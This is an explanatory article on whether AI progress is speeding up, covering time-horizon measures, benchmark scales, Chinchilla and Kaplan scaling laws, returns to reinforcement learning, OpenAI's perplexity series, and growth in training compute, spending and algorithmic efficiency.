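# Is AI Progress Slowing Down or Speeding Up?

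## What it means for AI progress to slow down or speed up

The pace of AI progress is how quickly artificial intelligence systems become more capable, in tests or at work. Interest in the pace grew with large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Governments, investors and safety researchers follow it because it affects when AI might match people across most intellectual work, a level many of them call artificial general intelligence (AGI). They disagree about the pace, partly because "faster" and "slower" have several meanings.

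On 5 November 2026 METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates what AI systems can do, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It concluded that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Later that month the writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the best-known charts of AI progress are wrong about real work. Both could be right, because METR compared one company's speed with its own past, while Naam compared what AI systems achieve on everyday research tasks with what forecasters had projected.

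### Level, rate and acceleration

The level of capability is what AI systems can do on a given date. The rate of progress is how much that level rises in a month or a year, and acceleration is a rise in the rate. A single astonishing new system is evidence of a high level, but not of a fast rate. Measuring the rate requires systems from at least two dates, and showing acceleration requires at least three.

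METR popularized one measure of the level of AI capability, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Suppose the horizon is one hour and doubles every seven months, which was METR's older estimate according to the post *METR Time Horizons*. It reaches two hours after seven months, four after fourteen, eight after twenty-one and sixteen after twenty-eight. Each gain in hours is bigger than the last, so a chart of the horizon in hours curves upward, but the doubling time stays at seven months. This is exponential growth at a constant rate, a factor of about 3.3 a year.

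Progress speeds up if the doubling time shortens, for example from seven months to four at month fourteen. The horizon then grows from four hours at month fourteen to eight at month eighteen, sixteen at month twenty-two, and about 45 at month twenty-eight, compared with sixteen on the steady path. The yearly growth factor rises from 3.3 to 8.

A horizon that starts at h₀ and doubles every T months follows h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/T). Its base-2 logarithm is log₂ h₀ + t/T, a straight line with slope 1/T. So steady exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic chart, and acceleration bends the line upward. Some forecasters expect superexponential growth, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking. If the first doubling took seven months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into 7 ÷ 0.1 = 70 months. No real quantity can double infinitely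 many times in a finite period, so the pattern would have to break before month 70.

A sudden jump in capability can look like acceleration. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written in spring 2026, Benjamin Todd asked why Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview seemed to be above the earlier trend in programming tasks. One possible explanation he gave was an unusually large training run, which would bring later capabilities forward without speeding up the gains after it. Another was that Anthropic had fallen behind its rivals and then caught up. A company can speed up in this way while the frontier, meaning the best system anyone has built, keeps improving at the same rate.

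Distinguishing a lasting change in the rate of progress from a one-time jump or noise requires statistics. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research institute Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of four measures, using the logarithm of time horizons. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted them to early results only and tested how well they predicted later ones. On three measures, a pair of lines predicted best, outperforming the single line. One line covered older models and the other covered "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. The reasoning line started higher and climbed two to three times as steeply, so progress both jumped and accelerated. Several smoothly bending curves also predicted well, so the exact growth rate remains uncertain. All three measures rely heavily on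 mathematics and programming.

### The same results on two scales

Suppose that four models come out a year apart and that each completes six percentage points more of a fixed set of tasks than the last. On METR's task collection, six points of score correspond to about one doubling of the time horizon, by the estimate in the essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. If the weakest model has a horizon of one hour, the results look like this:

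| Year | Tasks completed | Gain in points | Time horizon | Gain in hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | – | 1 hour | – |
| 1 | 36% | 6 | 2 hours | 1 |
| 2 | 42% | 6 | 4 hours | 2 |
| 3 | 48% | 6 | 8 hours | 4 |

For the same models and the same answers, progress is steady when measured in points, but each year's gain is double the previous year's when measured in hours.

Settling which picture is right would require an interval scale, on which equal steps always stand for equal amounts, as on a thermometer. The essay mainly argues that nobody has one for AI capability. As evidence against using hours, it notes that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If minutes measured capability directly, the step from one version to the next would exceed all AI progress up to the earlier one. The time people take tends to grow exponentially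 as tasks get harder for them, so the essay favours the view that the logarithm of the horizon is closer to capability. There is still a decent case for hours, since employers pay for labour by the hour and a doubled horizon may be worth roughly double to them.

Combining many tests does not remove the difficulty. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score, which Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes the method, reports that capability rose linearly over time. The method uses neither dates nor computing power, so it does not assume this trend. But after extending the series back to December 2021, Epoch AI estimates that frontier models' scores rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards.

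But the size of a point depends on the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, stretched or shifted to fit. On a given benchmark, a rise from 50% to 73% then counts as much as a rise from 88% to 95%, because each multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. The essay on y-axes argues that benchmarks need not share one curve, and that without this assumption the data determine the order of the models but not the distances between them. It also acknowledges that replacing one common curve with another would change little in the broad picture. METR's finding about Anthropic depends on the same assumption, because the doubling in pace was measured in points per year on the company's own version of the ECI.

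### How developers make and run a model

A model is a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values, called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model processes text and other data piece by piece and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. The training program then adjusts the parameters so that the piece that actually came next would have had a higher probability. The average prediction error is called the loss, and its exponential is called perplexity. Perplexity is easier to interpret, since a perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely pieces. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #197* in December 2026 that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had published the perplexity of its base models (models after pretraining alone) over time and proposed it as a measure of progress.

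Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes next. The model attempts tasks, a checker scores the results, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Checking a sum, or whether a program runs, is much easier than checking a business plan. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that developers now train all major general-purpose models this way to improve their reasoning, with striking results where answers are easy to verify.

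Inference means running a trained model, which uses computation for every answer. A user can often get a better answer by paying for longer reasoning or several attempts. A higher test score can therefore come from a better model or from more computation per question.

Compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train or run a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training compute limits the size of the model developers can train and the amount of data they can train it on, while inference compute limits how much people can use it. Data provides the examples and tasks used in training. Algorithms are the methods for training and running models. Better algorithms reach the same performance with less compute, which is called a gain in algorithmic efficiency. Finding better algorithms takes researchers, who also need compute for experiments.

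### Outrunning expectations and outrunning inputs

All these inputs, together with the money that pays for them, are the fundamentals of AI progress. People who say AI has "lost touch with its fundamentals" usually mean that it is overhyped, with expectations rising faster than capability. People who say AI is "outpacing its fundamentals" may mean nearly the opposite, that capability has risen faster than one would predict from the inputs. We can check the first claim by comparing old predictions with what systems now do, and the second by comparing what systems now do with the inputs and their cost.

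AI can be overhyped even when its capabilities keep pace with its inputs. For example, a developer might quadruple its training compute and get exactly the improvement its formulas predicted, while its shareholders had expected twice as much. Naam accuses the forecasters of this kind of hype.

Capability can also grow faster than training compute while the public is unimpressed. Bengio and colleagues report that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% at the start of 2025 to about 25% that October. They say such gains came largely without larger training runs. Yet in the spring of 2026, Todd wrote that most people were still debating whether AI had hit a plateau. The 2025 gains outpaced training compute, but they did require more inference compute, because reasoning models use more of it.

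This ordinarily happens through steady efficiency gains. It can happen more dramatically through self-acceleration, in which AI systems do part of the research that improves AI systems. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats capability as the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", which are improvements in method that make each operation achieve more. Suppose compute and multipliers each double twice a year, so capability doubles four times. For capability to double eight times a year with no faster growth in compute, the multipliers must double six times, three times their old rate. New methods come from both labour and experiments. In a simple model that weights the two equally, and with no extra compute for experiments, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times the labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times. She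 adds that ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the help from AI would have to keep growing just to hold the new pace. The ninefold figure depends heavily on the equal weights, and if experiments matter more than labour, AI must do even more to produce the same speed-up.

Whether capability has grown faster than its inputs also depends on which inputs are counted. METR was "confident" that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose work Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. These findings can both be true, because a company may keep the growth of its training runs steady while spending much more on staff and experiments.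 Its models' capability would then grow faster than training compute but not faster than its total spending.

### The evidence and its reach

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) divides its measurements into the inputs to AI research, the process by which researchers turn those inputs into capabilities, and the outputs. Most of the evidence in the wider debate fits these categories, but records of games and forecasts provide comparisons that fall outside them.

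| Evidence | What it can measure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling laws (formulas that predict loss or performance from model size, data and compute) | The return on more compute under known methods | Whether lower loss means more useful work |
| Records of compute, spending and efficiency | Growth of the inputs | What the inputs yield |
| Chess and Go programs | Playing strength against computing power over decades | Whether tasks without fixed rules behave alike |
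| Benchmarks and the ECI | Performance on set questions, and the order of models | The true size of each step |
| Time horizons | The length of well-defined tasks that models complete | Messy work, and tasks longer than those in the test |
| Measurements inside AI companies | Success on actual research work, and staff estimates of their own speed-up | Whether outsiders would reach the same figures |
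| Productivity experiments, adoption and revenue | Effects on output, and what customers will pay | Capability that firms have not yet put to use |
| Past forecasts | The gap between expectation and result | Whether the next forecast errs the same way |

Todd calls revenue his favourite "benchmark" because it is hard to fake. But a company's revenue can also soar because it takes customers from a rival, with no change in the field as a whole. He also watches the rental price of AI chips, which had fallen by around 30% a year and then rose 30% in four months. The rise could mean that AI work is becoming more valuable, but it could also reflect a temporary shortage of chips. New discoveries are another possible sign. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate of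 discovery.

Benchmarks also become saturated as scores approach the maximum. A saturated benchmark can no longer separate good systems from better ones, so a flat line there is no evidence of a slowdown. Researchers then write a harder test, but its scores do not continue the old series. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, an essay of May 2025, credits METR with getting around this by timing how long people needed for each task, which put easy and hard tests on one scale. This method works only while someone can supply tasks long enough that the newest models fail them. By November 2026 METR's own staff were describing this difficulty, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

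## What scaling laws predict about returns to computing power

Researchers fit a scaling law to many training runs and use it to predict the result of a larger one. The best-known laws predict how much a given increase in compute should reduce pretraining loss, which provides a baseline for the claim that AI is outpacing its inputs.

### The power laws of 2020

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of up to 23 billion tokens. A token is the piece of text, often a word or part of one, that a model predicts at each step. They found that loss fell smoothly as they increased model size, data or compute, provided the other two were not holding the model back. For compute, spent in the most efficient way, they fitted

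L = (C₀/C)^0.050

where L is the loss, C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant.

Under this power law, each doubling of compute multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.05), a cut of about 3.4%. Halving the loss takes twenty doublings, or about a million times the compute. The exponents for parameters and data were 0.076 and 0.095, so halving the loss takes about 9,000 times the parameters or 1,500 times the data when only that input is scarce. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trends flattening at the upper end, but noted that they must do so before the loss reaches zero.

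### The Chinchilla formula

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with an explicit floor. Researchers call it the Chinchilla law, after a model the team then built according to its results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms make up the reducible loss. One is the penalty for a finite model and the other is the penalty for finite data. The constants A and B set the size of these penalties, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

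Training compute (C) is about six operations per parameter (N) per token of data (D), or C ≈ 6ND, so a developer with a fixed compute budget must choose between a larger model and more data. Under the 2020 results, the best use of 100 times the compute was to train a model about 29 times larger on only 3.5 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about tenfold.

The formula also shows how much more compute it takes to halve the reducible loss. At the best split of the budget, moving a little compute from parameters to data gains nothing, which requires αA/N^α = βB/D^β. The two penalties therefore stay in a fixed ratio as the budget grows, and halving their sum means halving each. The first halves when N grows by a factor of 2^(1/α), and the second when D grows by a factor of 2^(1/β). With the published exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, these factors are 7.7 and 11.9,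 so halving the reducible loss takes their product, or about 91 times the compute.

This result is sensitive to the exponents. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and refitted the formula. Their exponents lower the factor to about 49. They traced the discrepancy to rounding in the published values and to an optimization program that had stopped too early, which Hoffmann's team confirmed. The new fit also implies an ideal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which matches the ratio the team used to train Chinchilla, whereas the original constants implied about 70. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) fits the formula to 217 points, which lowers the factor to about 33.

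| Fit | α | β | Growth in parameters | Growth in data | Compute to halve reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 0.34 | 0.28 | 7.7× | 11.9× | 91× |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 7.3× | 6.7× | 49× |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* | 0.3511 | 0.4587 | 7.2× | 4.5× | 33× |

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and about 1.4 trillion tokens of training data, or 20 tokens per parameter. The constants estimated by Besiroglu and colleagues give it a predicted loss of 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.974, where 1.817 is the floor. Using 49 times as much compute would lower this loss to about 1.896, a fall of only 4%. Even infinite compute would lower it by only 8%, because the floor makes up most of the total.

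Fitting five constants to a few hundred runs is hard to do reliably. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which starts a search from each of 4,500 combinations of values and keeps the best result. Even a formula that fits small runs well may predict large ones badly. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on runs bigger than those used to fit it and found its predictions were poor and got worse as the gap in compute widened. The 217 points behind the factor of 33 all come from runs below 10²¹ FLOP, whereas GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵, or 20,000 times that limit. The formula is therefore weak evidence about the exact return on compute at today's frontier.

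### Is this a poor return?

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that the returns to computing power are poor. He defines accuracy as the reciprocal of the loss, so halving the loss doubles the accuracy. Under the 2020 law, the compute required then grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists often call a problem tractable if the resources needed to solve it grow as a fixed power of its size, but the powers they have in mind rarely exceed three. Ord adds that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much compute as the model before, and that people in any other field would expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources. He thinks better algorithms don't solve the problem, because they reduce the compute needed for each level of quality by some factor but don't change how steeply it rises with quality.

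In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, Ord said that halving the remaining error takes a million times the compute. That figure matches the total loss under the 2020 formula. The Chinchilla formula, however, has a floor below which loss cannot fall. If "remaining error" means the loss above that floor, halving it takes between 33 and 91 times the compute, though the floor also means that total loss could never halve. Ord is therefore right that more compute reduces loss only slightly, but the million-fold figure overstates how fast returns diminish above the floor.

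His argument concerns progress per unit of resources, but developers have been adding resources very quickly. He cites estimates that training compute grew fourfold a year while better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of three, which together amount to twelvefold annual growth. At that pace, a 49-fold increase takes about nineteen months. Chinchilla's reducible loss of 0.157, the part above the floor, would halve in each nineteen-month period, falling by 0.078 in the first, 0.039 in the second and 0.020 in the third.

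If inputs grow steadily, scaling laws predict that total loss will fall more and more slowly. Under these laws, capability can accelerate only if inputs grow faster or each further reduction in loss is worth more than the last. Ord allows for the second possibility, writing that real-world impact may scale much better than technical measures of quality, and that financial returns might even rise faster than the cost. Early enthusiasts for scaling could have been right to build bigger models despite the poor exponents, because there was plenty of room to spend more and the potential reward was a system that could do a large share of human work.

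### From loss to skill

Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with any particular skill. Suppose one token in a thousand is the crucial step of an argument, and a model gives the right continuation there a probability of 1%. A better model gives it 90%, so it usually makes a step that the old one almost always missed. The loss on those tokens falls from 4.61 to 0.11, but the average over all tokens falls by only 0.0045, or about 0.2% of Chinchilla's loss.

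Small improvements in accuracy on each step can also produce large improvements on long tasks. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake causes failure, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the task in 37% of its attempts. At 99.9% per step, it completes 90%. One of Ord's own essays, summarized in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, uses a similar mathematical model to explain why AI systems succeed less often on longer tasks. It assumes that a system has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. If so, halving that chance doubles the system's time horizon.

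In both examples, a small fall in loss could bring a large gain in skill, but it doesn't have to. The average could fall by the same 0.0045 because the model had become slightly better at predicting punctuation. A model can also improve at tasks with no change in its pretraining loss, for example when reinforcement learning trains it to check its work. And a system that can detect and fix its mistakes is less fragile than the 100-step example assumes. A scaling law for loss doesn't predict which skills will improve or when, so forecasting that requires measurements of the skills themselves.

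### Reinforcement learning and inference compute

Since 2024, developers have also relied on using compute for RL training and longer reasoning at inference. There is much less published evidence on the returns to these uses than on the returns to pretraining. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, October 2025) draws on charts that OpenAI released for o1, its first reasoning model, and o3, a successor. The charts plot scores on AIME, a mathematics contest for strong high-school students, against compute on a logarithmic axis.

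o1's score rose from roughly 20% to 80% with 100 times more inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times more RL compute. Since RL compute raised the score about half as much, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the RL compute. The chart for o3 fits this estimate, as its score rose from about 26% to 88% with a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. Ord concludes that, in general, ten times the RL compute improves performance about as much as three times the inference compute. Using rougher estimates of how inference compares with pretraining, he calculates that a jump like that from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about 100 times the pretraining compute, would take a million times the RL compute.

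He attributes RL's inefficiency partly to how little a model learns from each attempt. In pretraining it can learn from every token, while in RL it may write thousands of tokens and then get a single score. By his figures, RL supplies less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation.

RL nevertheless gave good returns on added compute at first, because developers had used so little for it. The table shows why that could not last. Pretraining compute is set to 1, and RL compute rises tenfold at each step.

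| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09× |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8× |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5× |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2× |

Each tenfold increase brings roughly the same gain in test scores. The first adds 9% to the cost of training, and the last multiplies it by nine. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, showed a chart suggesting that its Grok 4 had already reached the third row. Ord expected perhaps one more jump from RL before the cheap gains ended. Developers would then have to rely on longer reasoning, which costs more every time someone uses the model.

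Ord's argument has several weaknesses. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts, so he had to infer the scale from the axes' spacing. The training curves cover only one company and one kind of test, whose answers are easy to check. His two kinds of scaling are also hard to separate, since he says the first round of RL let models make good use of about thirty times more reasoning. More fundamentally, the curves describe the methods of 2024 and 2025, and a better RL method would change them.

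Outsiders disagreed on how much RL compute o3 had used. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, guessed in *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (May 2025) that it was similar to the compute used to pretrain GPT-4, whereas Ord thought it was much less. Redwood still thought companies could use about thirty times more RL compute with the hardware they had. It thought the tighter limit at the time was the supply of useful training tasks, which companies were expanding rapidly.

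Benchmark results since then confirm that the shift to RL improved models' capabilities, but they show less clearly whether its returns are fading. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that the faster growth of its capability index roughly coincides with reasoning models and a growing focus on RL. Epoch AI later compared four measures and found no acceleration on the fourth, an index based on a programming test called WeirdML V2. That test gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent RL training had not focused on. The contrast suggests that RL gains are concentrated in the settings developers train for, though Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data and could have missed a change.

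None of these results plots performance against RL compute, so they cannot confirm or refute Ord's exponents. Isolating the effect of RL compute became harder in 2026, because pretraining began improving quickly again, at least at OpenAI.

### OpenAI's perplexity series

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures that companies usually keep secret. *Perplexity and Intelligence* charts the log-perplexity (the loss) of OpenAI's base models on a held-out sample of the company's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model about 0.76. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68. If the logarithms are natural, the drop from 0.99 to 0.76 means that perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1.

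The decline was very uneven. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* says the chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then a steep fall beginning with GPT-5.3. He infers that from 2023 to late 2025 OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from the shift to reasoning models. This supports Ord's view that pretraining had stalled. It also fits a remark in The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow*, from around the launch of GPT-5.5. But the fall in 2026 counts against Ord's suggestion that developers may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence.

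OpenAI attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only in smaller part to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably make a sudden run of discoveries in pretraining as soon as 2027. He cites mathematics as a precedent, where OpenAI's models began producing "groundbreaking results" on open problems after the company upgraded to the model that scored 0.76.

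Mowshowitz accepts that account but doubts it shows that lower perplexity caused the mathematical ability, because the models were improving in many other ways at the same time. He also quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. So although the series is a good record of when prediction improved, it is little help in forecasting what the next improvement will bring.

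The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because nobody knows the floor for this dataset. The fit by Besiroglu and colleagues implies a compute exponent of about 0.178. With that exponent, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 matches the effect of using 2.7 times as much compute if the floor is zero, 13 times if it is 0.5, and about 125 times if it is 0.65. The real exponent for OpenAI's code may be quite different, but the same two scores would still fit either a modest gain or an enormous one. Pachocki expects progress on perplexity to slow near the floor, while smaller gains correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. If he is right, capability could be accelerating even as the curve flattens.

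The shape of the curve may partly reflect how OpenAI measured it. Models differ in how they divide text into tokens, and OpenAI changed its method between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new method splits a passage into 90 tokens instead of 100, an equally good model will have an 11% higher loss per token. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this and so could hide some progress after GPT-4. Ord suspects a measurement artifact, according to Mowshowitz, who doubts it. The choice of test also matters, because training on more code may improve a model's scores on code by more than its general ability.

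Pachocki proposes perplexity as a shared measure of pace, with common limits that developers would promise not to cross until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough. A perplexity limit has a clear advantage over a cap on compute, because it would also account for better pretraining algorithms. But a company could stay within the limit and still make its systems much more capable through gains in reasoning, which OpenAI acknowledges can increase capabilities drastically without lowering perplexity.

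Companies can compare their models' scores when they use the same test and the same way of dividing text. Microsoft has already made such a comparison with OpenAI's permission, reporting 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to the score for the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested that other companies might need to report bits per byte, which measures loss per unit of text instead of per token. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the proposal does not specify who would verify that a company had met the conditions for going further.

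## How fast compute, spending and efficiency have grown, and what could limit them

Scaling laws describe how much models improve with extra compute. The pace of progress also depends on how quickly developers add compute and how much more they can achieve with the same amount by improving their methods.

### Training compute since 2012

In May 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, published *AI and Compute*, which estimated how many operations were used to train well-known systems. The largest training runs grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go program, doubling every 3.4 months, or growing 11.5-fold a year. At the traditional pace for computer chips, a doubling every two years, they would have grown only about sevenfold over the same period.

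Most of the difference came from running more chips for longer, which costs money. In *Interpreting AI Compute Trends* (2018), Ryan Carey calculated that the cost of the largest experiments was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, and that this could last at most another 3.5 to 10 years. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much arithmetic each year, spending must grow by a factor of 11.5 ÷ 1.4 = 8.2 a year for compute to keep growing by a factor of 11.5. At that rate, a $10 million run in 2018 would be followed by a $3 trillion run in 2024. Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University made a similar case in 2022, and added that developers would struggle to get enough chips.

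The critics were right, and the trend ended even sooner than Carey expected. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, took about twice the compute of AlphaGo Zero. Doubling every 3.4 months would have meant about 550 times AlphaGo Zero's compute by then.

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 systems and reports slower growth, with training compute doubling about every 20 months until around 2010 and about every six months afterwards. It also identifies a separate group of very large models, beginning around 2015, whose compute doubled about every ten months. AlphaGo Zero used far more compute than almost any other system of its time, and a short series that ends on such an outlier overstates how fast the field's compute was growing.

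Epoch AI, which Sevilla directs, estimates that training compute for frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year, doubling every five to six months. Stanford HAI's *2025 AI Index Report* (2025) gives a doubling time of five months. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released 28 months later, used about 5 × 10²⁶, or 25 times as much. As a rough check, that works out to about fourfold growth a year. Training compute therefore grew quickly but steadily up to mid-2025, so a change in its growth rate is unlikely to explain why benchmark scores began rising faster in 2024.

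A new flagship model does not always use more training compute than the last one. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released less than six months before GPT-5. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI was getting better returns at the time from more reinforcement learning on a smaller model than from more pretraining. Epoch AI expected training compute to rise again with GPT-6.

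Big models are also expensive to run. In December 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* noted that Anthropic charged $75 per million tokens of output from Claude 3 Opus but only $15 for the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Bloomberg and The Information had reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were disappointed with their latest large runs. The research firm SemiAnalysis disagreed, claiming that Anthropic had successfully trained a large Claude 3.5 Opus but kept it in-house and used it to generate training data for Sonnet. If so, counting only released models understates the compute used to build them.

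No comparable public estimates exist for the leading closed models of 2026, because developers don't publish the parameter and token counts needed to make them. The fall in OpenAI's perplexity that year could reflect much larger pretraining runs, better methods or both.

### Cheaper chips and bigger budgets

Compute grows because each dollar buys more arithmetic and because developers spend more dollars. Cottier and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, found that the cost of the most expensive runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Arithmetic per dollar improves by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Multiplying the two gives

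2.4 × 1.4 ≈ 3.4

which falls somewhat short of the four- to fivefold growth in compute. Measurement error may explain part of the missing factor of 1.2 to 1.5. Another part probably comes from lower-precision arithmetic, which lets a chip do more operations per second by rounding its numbers more coarsely. Higher spending accounts for more than half of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

Spending can't outgrow the economy forever. The trend found by Cottier and colleagues leads to a training run costing roughly $1 billion in 2027. If the cost of the largest run keeps rising 2.4-fold a year from there, while a world economy of $110 trillion grows 5% a year in nominal terms, a single run would cost 1% of world output in about 2035 and all of it in about 2041. Once the budget could grow only as fast as the economy, with compute per dollar rising 1.4-fold a year, compute would grow by a factor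 of 1.05 × 1.4 ≈ 1.5 a year. Its doubling time would lengthen from under six months to nearly two years.

According to Tom's Hardware, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital expenditure of about $725 billion for 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025. Three more years of 77% growth would bring their combined annual spending to about $4 trillion in 2029, around an eighth of what the whole US economy now produces in a year. These budgets also pay for ordinary cloud computing, and much of the AI share is spent on serving customers.

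Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to company accounts reported in *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia*, an article in the Hungarian business paper Világgazdaság. Serving paying users took 27% of this, or $2.4 billion. The other $6.5 billion covered training, research and free use, among other things. A company can therefore spend far more on research computing without any single training run growing faster than before.

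In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts. That could power about 675,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the standard of 2023, at 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling. If each chip achieved 40% of its peak speed, a 100-day training run would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁷ operations, nearly five times the estimate for Grok 4. Newer chips do more per watt, so the actual limit is higher.

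### How much less compute better methods need

The direct way to measure algorithmic efficiency is to fix a level of performance and track how much less compute is needed to reach it later. Hernandez and Tom Brown did this in 2020 for AlexNet's accuracy at classifying images. By 2019, a newer network could match it with 44 times less training compute. The compute required had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year.

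Researchers rarely retrain an old language model with new methods, so estimates for language rely more on statistics. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gathered more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which each parameter and each token of data is worth more in later years. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months (plausible range 5 to 14). Efficiency therefore grew about 2.8-fold a year (range 1.8 to 5.3), and this estimate is the main source of the often-quoted threefold figure.

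In his post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher used broad benchmark scores instead of loss to estimate how much less training compute a model needed to match a score that earlier models had reached.

| Estimate | Level held fixed | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy on images | 1.7× |
| Ho and colleagues | Loss on standard collections of text | 2.8× |
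| Scher | Score on broad benchmarks | Up to about 60× |

The estimates differ partly because the methods count different things. Gains from reinforcement learning affect Scher's measure but hardly affect the one based on loss. Developers may also tune a small model specifically for the tests.

Small models can also learn from large ones. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute to train a large model, then five to train a small one that learns from the large model's answers and gets the same score. If we count only the small model, the compute requirement has fallen 20-fold. But the company used 105 units in total, and the small model could not have reached that score with so little compute without the large one. A high rate of catch-up therefore shows how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls, but overstates how much more capability the same compute would produce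 at the frontier, where there is no better model to learn from.

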